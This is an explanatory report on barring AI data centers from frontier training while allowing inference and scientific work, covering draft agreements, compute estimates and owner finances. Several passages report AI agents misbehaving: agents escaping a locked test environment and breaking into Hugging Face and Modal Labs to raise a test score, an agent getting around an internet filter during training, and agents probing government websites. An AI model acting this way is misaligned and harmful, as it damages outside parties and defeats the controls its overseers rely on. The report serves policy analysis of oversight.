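# Restricting existing AI data centers to inference and scientific work: would it pay, and would it hold?

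## What it means to bar a data center from training

An AI data center is a building, or a group of buildings, full of chips designed for the arithmetic that AI models need. Its owner can use the chips to train a new model or to run an existing one. Several proposals for limiting AI would stop owners from training more capable models but let them keep using the chips to answer users' requests with existing models and to do scientific work, such as searching for drugs and modeling weather and climate. A permitted-use regime is a set of rules that lets a data center operate only for listed kinds of work.

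Campaigners have called for a pause in AI development since at least 2023. In 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies began to argue publicly for slowing down. By then the industry and its lenders had put enormous sums into data centers, and anyone drafting an agreement to pause or slow development has to decide what happens to them.

### Clusters, and who pays for them

The working unit of an AI data center is the cluster, a set of AI chips networked so they can work on one job. When a developer trains a large model, thousands of chips each process a share of the data, and every few seconds they must combine their results before any of them can continue. Running a finished model takes far less coordination, because each request occupies only a handful of chips (a few dozen for the largest models) and doesn't depend on other requests. So an owner who built a cluster for training has paid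 for more network capacity than serving users requires.

The owner of a cluster is often not the company that uses it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google own many of the largest clusters, use part of the capacity themselves and rent out the rest. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Iren, are companies that mainly rent out AI chips, often bought with debt. Their tenants include AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to their models but rent much of their computing power. Many owners have borrowed money using their chips and their tenants' rental contracts as security.

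A ban on training would spread losses through those contracts. Many are take-or-pay, meaning the tenant pays for reserved capacity whether or not it uses it. If a developer has reserved a cluster for five years to train its next models and a new law forbids the training, it still owes the rent and has to find other work for the chips or other money. If it stops paying, the neocloud loses the income it uses to repay its loans. The lender can then seize the chips, but no buyer may use them for training, the purpose that set their price. A large cloud company has other businesses and could bear such a loss for some time, but a neocloud is much less able to. CoreWeave's shares fell 17% in October 2026, which *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) attributes to doubts about AI revenue, not fear of regulation.

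### Training, post-training and inference

A language model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training is any computation that sets or changes these numbers. In the first stage, pre-training, a program feeds the model a piece of text such as "the capital of France is" and compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual word. It then adjusts the weights slightly to make "Paris" more likely. The program repeats this over trillions of words.

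Post-training is further training of an existing model. A developer might give the model ten thousand programming problems, have it write several solutions to each, run the solutions against tests, and adjust the weights to make successful approaches more common. Developers use this method, called reinforcement learning, to turn a model that only continues text into one that can complete tasks.

Inference, also called serving, means running a finished model to answer requests. When a user asks for a letter to a landlord, the model produces it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its weights don't change. Enforcing a rule against training requires distinguishing it from inference inside the machine, which is harder than it sounds because training can include inference. In the programming example, the model writes the trial solutions through inference, and only the adjustment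 that follows changes the model.

### Counting computation

Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a chip. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per parameter for every token of training text, and inference takes about two FLOP per parameter for every token the model reads or writes. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text would therefore need

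6 × (100 billion) × (15 trillion) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That is close to 10²⁵ FLOP, which only the most expensive models had passed by 2025. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to lead to catastrophe, has drafted an international agreement to prevent it. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft cites an estimate of about 30 models above that level, the first of which was GPT-4.

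FLOP measure the amount of work in a job. Because chips differ in speed, analysts measure the capacity of the machine that does the job in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the number formats common in training. At a sustained 40% of that rate, one chip would take some 700 years to complete the run above, and a cluster of 10,000 would take about 26 days. A regulator can limit the job, the machine or both. MIRI's draft limits both, and its rules for clusters start at 16 H100-equivalents. That much hardware cost very roughly $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own it.

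The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much serving would occupy such a cluster. An answer of 700 tokens from the 100-billion-parameter model takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, so the training run uses as much computation as more than 60 billion such answers. The comparison is crude because chips usually run further below their peak speed when they serve users, and a model working through a long task may write hundreds of times as many tokens as a chatbot does in a reply. Still, an owner who loses a training customer needs a very large number of paying requests to replace that customer.

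### The economic offramp

An agreement could offer the owners of AI data centers an economic offramp instead of ordering the clusters to shut down. It would forbid frontier training (training at the scale of the most capable current models, or above a limit that the agreement sets) but let the owners keep the machines and earn what they can from everything else.

MIRI's draft agreement contains the main parts of such a restriction, although its purpose is to prevent superintelligence rather than to protect investments. States would move all but the smallest clusters into monitored facilities. The chips could keep running there as long as inspectors could confirm that they did no prohibited training or research. If inspectors could not verify a facility's chips, it would have to close. The draft expressly permits narrow applications such as medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial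 automation.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a milder design, in which each company would log all its computing by type of work and publish the shares. In the paper's example, research and development aimed at stronger capabilities takes 66% of a company's computing without pacing and 20% with it, and serving customers then takes 51%. This would slow capabilities research without banning it. As with a ban, the economics would depend on finding other uses for the chips moved off that research.

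The political case for an offramp is that it would give people who would otherwise fight an agreement less reason to do so. A shutdown would cost owners, tenants and lenders nearly all the income they expected from the machines, giving them all reason to lobby against it. If permitted work brought in, say, two thirds of that income, they would lose only the remaining third, and some might prefer a predictable rule to a long political fight. A ban on training would also remove a cost for developers. MacCarthy and Klaus say developers face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each spends astronomical sums on new models because its rival does. They expect a slower build-out of data centers to ease this pressure and let developers concentrate on inference, "where the revenue is in any case". A training ban that bound every developer should have a similar but stronger effect. Hsiao (2026), in *AI slowdown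 calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race*, likewise suggests that a coordinated slowdown could ease developers' finances, but cautions that public evidence does not show cost pressure to be the motive behind the recent appeals for one.

The offramp can soften opposition only among companies that believe it will be profitable. MacCarthy and Klaus themselves see no guarantee that concentrating on inference would succeed as a business, since corporate customers are already moving to cheaper models and restricting use by their staff. Investors may have backed a developer for the models it has yet to build, in which case steady income from the old ones would do little to satisfy them. Chipmakers depend on selling new chips, so they would gain little from an arrangement that keeps existing clusters busy.

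### The calls to slow down

The debate sharpened after OpenAI revealed on July 21, 2026, that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). A week later, employees of the leading developers published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development should that ever become necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signers did not demand a slowdown yet. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures and noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the text.

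Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and a more capable version of the agent swarm that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He proposed independent evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies in democracies, then coordination with authoritarian states. But he wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that pacing was needed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI replied "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that this didn't commit him to any particular policy.

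In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and set out five principles for a federal law. The fifth comes closest to a permitted-use regime. As UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes it, the law could either limit the computing that companies devote to expanding capabilities, or forbid them to train and deploy models above a given capability level without adequate safeguards. A limit on computing would distinguish between uses of a cluster, much as Dean and Larsen propose. Amodei prefers the safeguards option, which would let a company that met the standard continue training at any scale.

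Anthropic also postponed the pre-training of its next model from November to January, though smaller research runs continued. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within hours with their own plan, which would cap how far AI may surpass humans and let a company raise the cap by proving its safeguards at each level.

Critics thought all this was too weak. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI said that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Charlie Bullock of the policy institute LawAI objected that the one federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted, an industry draft from October, would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. His complaint matters for the offramp because it suggests that a company's public support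 for pacing is a poor guide to how it will lobby once a bill threatens its business. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wanted Amodei to say whether he would favor an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. Amodei's first objection, that authoritarian states might get there first, would be much weaker under an agreement that actually bound China.

### Where governments stood in December 2026

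The most restrictive proposal in Washington was the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Unlike a permitted-use regime, the bill could restrict inference as well as training, because it would also require federal approval before companies deploy advanced systems. The effect on a cluster's owner would depend heavily on whether models already in service needed that approval.

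Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that President Trump rejected Amodei's September appeal because "whoever wins AI wins", and that Beijing dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook". Since then, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence has recommended steps similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators, and the United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither measure restricts what a data center may compute. Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, after midterm elections in which, according to MacCarthy and Klaus, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Many of those voters object to the buildings themselves, so a rule that keeps existing ones running might not satisfy them.

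### Three open questions

Whether allowing inference and scientific work could make a ban on training acceptable depends first on how much of that work customers would pay for. Training and research use a large part of AI developers' computing, so users, laboratories and weather services would have to buy enough inference and scientific computing to replace them.

The second question is how much permitted work can earn, and how that compares with what owners owe. Even a fully used cluster might earn too little. Its owner could cover electricity and staff but not the loan payments, or repay the loans but not deliver the return investors expected.

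The third question is whether the restriction would last. The chips can still train models for as long as they run, so the restriction is harder to keep in place if permitted work earns owners less than they expected. Those owners have the strongest motive to return to training, either by lobbying for an exception or by cheating.

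## What the proposals forbid and what they leave running

An owner's income under a permitted-use regime depends on the wording of the rules, and few proposals are detailed enough to estimate it. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft agreement that MIRI's Technical Governance Team published in November 2025. It has fifteen articles with commentary, and the team calls many of its numbers best guesses. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and either could veto decisions by the Coalition Technical Body, which would run the system day to day.

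### Training under the MIRI draft

Article IV would require states to ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the total computation, use only methods on an approved list, and wait for written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Anyone could do a smaller run without permission.

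A second version of the text accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Under Article IV of that version, silence from the agency for 30 days would count as approval, although the agency could extend the period as often as it liked. A company renting out training time would much prefer this version because it at least gives customers a default approval date.

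The upper limit is low. Training GPT-4 took more than ten times as much computation, and the cluster of 10,000 H100s in the earlier example would finish the largest legal run in about three days. Article IV doesn't limit how many such runs a cluster may do, so training small models could still bring in some business. But the definition of a training run includes large searches that train many variants of a model to find the best settings, so it would be hard for a developer to pass off one big experiment as a hundred small ones.

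Existing models get a tighter limit. The draft treats any further training of a model made before the agreement as post-training and bans post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the six-FLOP rule of thumb gives

10²³ ÷ (6 × 100 billion) ≈ 170 billion tokens,

or about 1% of the 15 trillion tokens in the earlier example. That should be plenty for adapting a model to a bank's documents or adding a year of news. It is far too little to rebuild the model, which is the intention. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Because developers have released the weights of many of them, the draft tries to stop people from greatly improving these models, not from using them.

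An owner couldn't rely on any of these numbers staying the same. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls threefold each year. At that rate, after three years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model that once needed 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, therefore expects AI to keep improving if only computing is capped. To address this, MIRI would restrict the research as well and let the head of the Technical Body change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, so a training job might become illegal after the customer had signed the contract but before the job began. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council (at first just the United States and China) approved it.

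### Medicine, self-driving cars and science

The draft has separate exemptions from its ban on AI research and from its limits on computation. Article VIII exempts research on specific applications from the ban, provided that it doesn't advance general cognitive abilities. It lists drug discovery, materials science, climate modeling, medical diagnostics and robots built for specific tasks. The limits on computation still apply to this research, so a laboratory that wanted to train a drug-discovery model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would also need a carve-out under Article IV.

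The Technical Body could grant such carve-outs for medical technology, self-driving vehicles, safety tests and other activities that its head considers safe. A carve-out could allow supervised runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, or create a presumption of approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Either the United States or China could veto a carve-out. The version that accompanies the book instead requires a two-thirds vote of the Executive Council. Carve-outs are discretionary in both versions, so a data center owner couldn't borrow against a future medical training contract as if the training were already legal.

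Much scientific computing needs no exemption because it doesn't involve training AI models. A conventional weather simulation solves equations for the movement of air and heat, and the commentary expressly allows monitored data centers to do non-AI work. However, Article VII lets the Technical Body slow the connections between chips to prevent training, and a simulation spread over thousands of chips also needs fast connections. A restriction that left a chatbot running normally could make the same cluster useless for large simulations, so an owner might have to choose between the two kinds of permitted work.

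### What owners keep

The draft sets its threshold at 16 H100-equivalents. It counts all AI chips in the same building as one cluster, along with any chips connected to each other at more than 25 gigabits per second, so an owner couldn't avoid the threshold by dividing a hall into groups of 16. States would have 120 days to find the clusters above the threshold and bring them into facilities declared to the Technical Body.

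Private owners would keep their chips. A large data center could stay where it was if its owner admitted inspectors and installed the required security. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger facility and use it remotely, which Scher and colleagues consider tolerable because cloud customers already work that way. They mention government seizure with compensation as one legal route to consolidation in the United States, but the draft doesn't depend on it.

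Owners would have fewer rights over their chips. Anyone moving chips would have to give 14 days' notice and get approval. Sales would normally be allowed within the coalition but not outside it. An owner couldn't scrap a broken chip without supervision or sell its parts without permission. A lender that seized a bankrupt neocloud's chips could still resell them, but more slowly and to fewer buyers.

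Some of the other restrictions could help existing owners. Article VI allows a cap on the production of new AI chips, set so that owners could replace old chips and expand modestly. Article VIII restricts research into faster or more efficient designs. Scher and colleagues want these measures because efficient chips are easier to hide and large stocks of chips make cheating quicker. But AI chips normally lose value as better ones arrive, and these rules would slow that loss considerably. The research restrictions would also cover improvements in the algorithms used for inference, so owners would lose one way to make inference cheaper.

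The most serious threat to income is Article VII, which would make owners switch off any chips whose use inspectors couldn't verify. Scher and colleagues expect that, until better monitoring technology exists, chips would have to be either shut down or watched by inspectors permanently on site. They estimate that an AI chip lasts only a few years. An owner whose chips sat idle for two years while inspectors prepared would lose much of the chips' lifetime income while still making loan payments.

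### Why the chips survive

MIRI's draft leaves existing chips intact, which is a little surprising given how dangerous MIRI thinks superintelligence would be. The main disadvantage, according to Scher and colleagues, is a shorter breakout time. A country that decided to cheat could begin training quickly, and other countries would have little time to stop it. If states instead destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, that country might need a decade or more to rebuild.

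Scher and colleagues accept it for two reasons. They think states can track the chips and verify their use, in which case the extra years aren't clearly worth the cost of switching everything off. They also want to give countries a reason to join. Members could keep using and making AI chips under supervision, while outsiders would lose access to new ones. Scher and colleagues say they tried to balance political viability against effectiveness, and concede they may not have found the best balance. They also admit that the arrangement relies on AI continuing to need large amounts of computation. If someone found a method that didn't, the surviving chips would be far more dangerous.

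So the offramp in the MIRI draft depends on confidence in verification. But in the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states couldn't verify rules on data center computations if they adopted such rules today, though they could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, such as efficient training across scattered data centers and rapid algorithmic progress, so MIRI's permanent inspectors might do better than the report's judgment implies. If the inspectors didn't, Article VII would require the shutdown that the rest of the draft tries to avoid.

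### Other designs

Other proposals would let existing clusters do more, mostly because they aim to slow or supervise frontier training rather than end it. Finke envisions phasing out a cap like MIRI's by raising it in steps as conditions are met, which would give owners some hope of training again. He contrasts this with the physicist Anthony Aguirre's view that some levels of AI capability should never be developed. If governments adopted Aguirre's view, a buyer would have to value a training cluster almost entirely on its permitted work.

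Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) would let companies continue frontier training under license. A developer planning a run at the frontier, which he put at 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024, would notify the government and submit a risk assessment. In time it might need approval before starting. Data centers would report how customers used them, and companies that refused oversight couldn't accumulate large numbers of advanced chips. For most data center owners, this would mean extra paperwork and perhaps a delay to a tenant's training run. Dean and Larsen's compute reallocation plan falls between this proposal and the MIRI draft.

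*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) considers the much harsher case of what governments would have to do if they imposed the same training limits only after someone had built a model that was dangerous merely to run. Barnett also worked on the MIRI draft.

| Design | Training limit | Inference limit | Science exemption | Treatment of owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for post-training; approval needed from 10²² | None on existing models, if inspectors can verify the use of the chips | Research on specific applications allowed; larger training runs need a carve-out | Keep their chips in declared, inspected facilities |
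| MIRI limits after a dangerous model exists (Barnett) | As above | Monitoring for forbidden work, or approved models only | Narrow, safe training still possible | Even small clusters may come under monitoring |
| Cap raised in steps (Finke) | A cap like MIRI's, which rises as conditions are met | None; the cap applies to training | None needed for work that trains nothing | Some prospect of returning to larger training runs |
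| Licensed frontier training (Belfield) | No fixed ban; notice and risk assessment from about 10²⁶ FLOP, later perhaps approval | Regulators could refuse release of a high-risk model | None needed below the threshold | Usage reports and audits; access to chips depends on compliance |
| Compute reallocation (Dean and Larsen) | Capabilities research falls from 66% to 20% of computing in their example | None; serving rises to 51% | Limit aimed only at capabilities research | Companies log and publish how they use their computing |

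For the owner of a large cluster, the MIRI draft and Belfield's plan differ mainly in how much training income they allow. Under Belfield's plan, a developer might still rent the whole cluster for months, while under the MIRI draft it would need the cluster for only a few days at a time. Inference looks safe under most of the proposals in the table, but that depends on which models the owner may serve.

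### Which models may still be served

The MIRI draft allows inference on models that already exist, including the versions of ChatGPT in service when the agreement begins. Scher and colleagues allowed this because they judged in August 2025 that running those models wouldn't substantially help anyone build superintelligence. They add that governments would have to control inference as well as training if someone had already trained a model that could cause catastrophic harm through inference or do much of the work of AI research.

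Barnett defines the dangerous class more exactly, as models that could directly cause catastrophic harm, models that could substantially aid the development of such models, and any model that someone could modify to do either. In 2026 he still wrote that existing systems fell outside this class, so inference on them could continue.

That judgment is open to challenge. Amodei argued in September that AI had already begun to speed up the development of its successors. OpenAI determined on August 7, 2026, that Astra, then its most capable model, might have critical cyber capabilities. Neither claim proves that a model meets Barnett's definition, because that depends largely on how much help counts as "substantially" aiding development. But regulators would have to set that threshold, and Barnett says nobody knows how to measure whether a system has crossed it. The newest models are the most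 likely to cross it, and customers presumably pay the most for them.

Controlling inference is also much harder than controlling training, because running a model takes so few chips. Barnett puts the weights of the leading open models at around one terabyte. Sixteen H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, hold 1.28 terabytes, so such a model could just about fit on a cluster small enough to escape MIRI's monitoring. No government could prove to another that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model, so the controls might have to stay in place for as long as the chips did.

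Barnett describes two ways to control inference on monitored chips, which would affect owners' income very differently. Inspectors could look for forbidden work, such as designing biological weapons or doing AI research, and allow the rest. Owners could then keep serving the newest models to most customers. Alternatively, inspectors could check that chips ran only approved models. If the approved list stopped at, say, the models of 2025, owners could not sell access to anything better. The approval requirement in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act could have a similar effect.

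OpenAI's monitoring of Astra gives an idea of how much computing the milder approach might take up. After its finding about Astra, the company required monitoring whenever that model ran with tools, and it estimated the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference computing it monitored. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported the same figure. If a fully occupied cluster had to supply that extra computing itself, about 83% of its capacity would remain for paying work (1 ÷ 1.2). The estimate comes from one company's early system, and OpenAI says the overhead varies substantially between workloads. An owner might be able to bear a loss of that size, but a ban on the newest models could be much worse.

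Inference controls might also bring large owners some customers. If states extended monitoring to small clusters, some people who run models on their own machines would have to rent capacity in a monitored facility instead.

### OpenAI's pause on tool use

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a pause that covered more than training. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traced the pause to an incident on September 20, when an agent in a training run got around a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause all other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

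Press coverage treated this mainly as a pause in training, and OpenAI's wording left it unclear whether customers would lose anything. But a regulator could easily apply the same rule to everyone. Tool use means letting a model run code, search the web or operate other software. Without it, a model can still translate a contract or draft a letter, but it can't test the program it has just written, check today's prices or work through a company's accounting system.

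Such a rule would probably cut permitted income sharply, because working with tools uses so much computation. An agent may call the model hundreds of times to finish one programming task, and each call is paid inference. A developer's loss would depend on how much of its revenue comes from the restricted models, how much of that revenue involves tools, and how customers respond. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer earns $100 million a month, 60% of it from its newest models, and that two thirds of that 60% depends on tools. The rule would put $40 million a month at risk. If customers moved half of that work to older, unrestricted models at half the price, the developer would recover $10 million and lose $30 million. Its rent under a take-or-pay contract would stay the same.

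If one company pauses voluntarily, its customers can go to a competitor, so data center owners as a group may lose little. If the rule bound every developer, customers would have to use older models or do without. The owners' losses would then depend on how well the older models could use tools and whether the regulator still allowed them to.

A ban on tool use could also undercut the exemption for science. A specialized model that predicts protein shapes doesn't need to browse the web or operate other programs. But a general model needs tools at every step if a chemist asks it to search the literature, write an analysis and run it on laboratory data. Unless the regulator made an exception, the chemist could do that work only with an older model, even though the MIRI draft expressly encourages drug discovery.

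## How much computing a ban would free, and whether it can serve users

Developers rarely disclose how they divide their chips between research and customers, so estimates of how much computing a ban would idle rely on outside evidence. The most careful public figures come from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the AI industry's computing and finances. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total capacity that five leading developers were using at the end of 2025.

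| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Its own figure for data center power |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's stock of chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power, in a memo to investors |
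| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's stock of chips and a guess at the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Company statements about its Colossus data centers |

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million. OpenAI's figure is fairly solid because the company disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that Epoch divided that power among the chips Nvidia was selling, using the power each type of server needs. As a check, Epoch converted OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion of cloud spending into chips at market rental prices and got 1.64 million. The DeepMind estimate is much less certain because Epoch has a reasonable idea of how many chips Google owns but had to guess DeepMind's share, which could be anywhere from 32% to 67%. All five figures count the capacity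 available to a developer, including chips that were sometimes idle.

### The share that goes to research

R&D compute is the computing a developer uses for experiments and training rather than for serving customers. Epoch estimates from reported figures that OpenAI split its 2025 computing roughly evenly between the two. A ban on all R&D would therefore free about 870,000 of OpenAI's estimated 1.74 million H100-equivalents, or between 630,000 and 1.1 million using half of Epoch's range.

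The even split was new for OpenAI. Epoch AI estimated from documents shown to investors in 2024 that the company spent about $5 billion on R&D compute that year and $1.8 billion on inference, so R&D took nearly three quarters of the total. For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI estimated from press reports that R&D took $4.1 billion and inference $2.7 billion, which puts R&D at 60%. In the same analysis, R&D took 79% of compute spending at MiniMax and 95% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that published accounts when they went public.

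R&D's share of computing may have fallen again in 2026 because customers' use grew quickly. But the number of chips has also grown, and Epoch expects OpenAI's computing to more than triple during the year. If R&D still used half of it at the end of the year, a ban would idle more than 2.6 million H100-equivalents at OpenAI alone.

### How far serving capacity would rise

If a developer moved all its R&D chips to serving, its serving capacity would rise by a factor of

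1 + R/I,

where R is the computing it now uses for R&D and I is what it uses for inference. An even split gives a factor of 2, and Anthropic's 60% gives 2.5. These factors overstate the increase somewhat, because cloud companies also serve the developers' models. Epoch thinks Microsoft may use up to a quarter as much computing to run OpenAI's models as OpenAI has in total. Counting that as existing inference lowers OpenAI's factor from 2 to about 1.7.

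World capacity would rise by less, since other companies use most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025, assuming chips go into service three months after sale. The five developers' 6.1 million would be 38% of that. If chips took six months to go into service, about 12 million would have been running, and the five would have had about half. The rest are used for recommendation systems for advertising, open models and video generators, among other things, but Epoch doesn't attempt a full breakdown.

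If half of the chips outside the five developers run models for users, world inference capacity is 8 million H100-equivalents, with 3.1 million at the developers and 4.9 million elsewhere. Adding the developers' 3.1 million of R&D compute would raise that capacity by a factor of 1.38. The factor would be 1.24 if all the outside chips already served users, and about 1.5 if half did but the world had only 12 million H100-equivalents in total.

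A complete ban might increase the world's inference capacity by a quarter to a half, almost at once. The industry absorbed a larger increase in 2025, when Epoch estimates that the world's stock of AI computing tripled. But much of that new capacity went to R&D, and better models helped attract users for the rest.

### If experiments stay legal

A ban on only the largest training runs would free far fewer chips. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three developers' total R&D compute spending with the cost of the final training runs behind their released models. Denain and Wu estimated the FLOP in each run, converted them to chip-hours at a plausible working speed, and multiplied by a rental price. Final runs made up 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went to smaller trial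 runs, artificial training data, basic research and unreleased models.

Three companies are a small sample, and the margins of error are wide. The percentages are also shares of spending. Final training runs probably account for a larger share of the computation, because they keep chips busier than experiments do.

The table below shows how the answer changes, assuming that all five developers split their computing evenly and that half of all other AI chips serve users.

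| Work the ban stops | Computing freed at the five developers | Factor for their own serving | Factor for world serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| All R&D | 3.1 million H100-equivalents | 2.0 | 1.38 |
| Half of R&D | 1.5 million | 1.5 | 1.19 |
| Final runs only, at 10% of R&D | 0.3 million | 1.1 | 1.04 |

MIRI's draft would stop nearly all R&D. Even small commercial models could exceed its training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4o mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper models of 2024, took between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The draft would also ban much of the research that the experiments are for. The training it allows couldn't keep the machines busy. At 40% of peak speed, 870,000 H100s working together would finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 48 minutes. Filling a year would take about 11,000 runs of the maximum legal size, and each would need written permission from inspectors.

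Dean and Larsen's reallocation plan would free 46% of a company's computing in their example, nearly as much as a complete ban would free at OpenAI.

A simple cap on the size of training runs, such as the one Finke discusses, could free much less computing than a ban. Developers could keep experimenting below the cap, and they would have a strong reason to, because getting more capability from each FLOP would be their only way to improve their models.

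### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Whether the freed chips could do the new work depends on how a model answers a request. The chips first process the prompt, a stage called prefill. Training clusters are well suited to this stage because the whole prompt is available from the start, so the chips can process thousands of tokens in parallel, much as they do in training. For the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples, a 10,000-token prompt takes 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, which two H100s could do in about half a second at their peak speed for 8-bit numbers.

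Writing the answer, which engineers call decoding, is different. The model produces one token at a time, and each depends on the tokens before it. For every new token the chips have to fetch the model's weights from memory. If each weight takes one byte, the weights fill 100 gigabytes, which fits on two H100s. Each H100 can read about 3,350 gigabytes per second, so fetching the weights once takes

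100 ÷ (2 × 3,350) ≈ 0.015 seconds,

or 15 milliseconds. The arithmetic for that token takes only about 0.05 milliseconds at peak speed. If the two chips served a single user, they would spend more than 99% of their time waiting for memory.

Operators reduce this waste by answering many users at once, so that the chips fetch the weights once and produce a token for each user. But the chips must also store intermediate results for every conversation and read them for each new token. If each conversation needs 2 gigabytes for this, the 60 gigabytes left on the two chips hold 30 conversations. Reading the weights and the stored results once then takes about 24 milliseconds and yields 30 tokens. The arithmetic units are busy for about 6% of that time.

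Agents use a chip's arithmetic units more than chatbots do, because agents read long files and tool results and write comparatively little. Even so, an operator that converts a training cluster to serving users will leave much of the arithmetic capacity it paid for unused.

H100-equivalents are therefore also a poor measure of serving capacity, because Epoch calculates them from peak arithmetic alone. Amazon's Trainium2 chips account for about half of Anthropic's capacity by power. Each counts as 0.66 of an H100 but reads memory at about 87% of an H100's speed, so Anthropic's chips are probably better at writing answers than their total in H100-equivalents suggests. An October 2026 report by Jason Li, listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, starts from the supply of fast memory instead. Li estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents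 at once on frontier models. Efficient open models would raise that to billions, so capacity depends far more on the choice of model than on the exact number of chips.

Some companies design chips specifically for inference. Groq, an American chip designer, put 230 megabytes of memory directly on its first chip, which can read it at up to 80 terabytes per second, about 24 times the speed of an H100's main memory. This makes answers arrive much faster, but just storing the 100-gigabyte model takes more than 400 of these chips. An H100 serves each user more slowly but is much more flexible. Converted training clusters could still lose business to inference chips if those kept improving. MIRI's limits on chip research and production would largely protect the clusters from this competition, but a ban on training alone would not.

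### Networks and distance

Serving users would leave most of a training cluster's network underused. If the network made up 15% of the cluster's cost, for example, a competitor who built only for serving could avoid most of that 15%.

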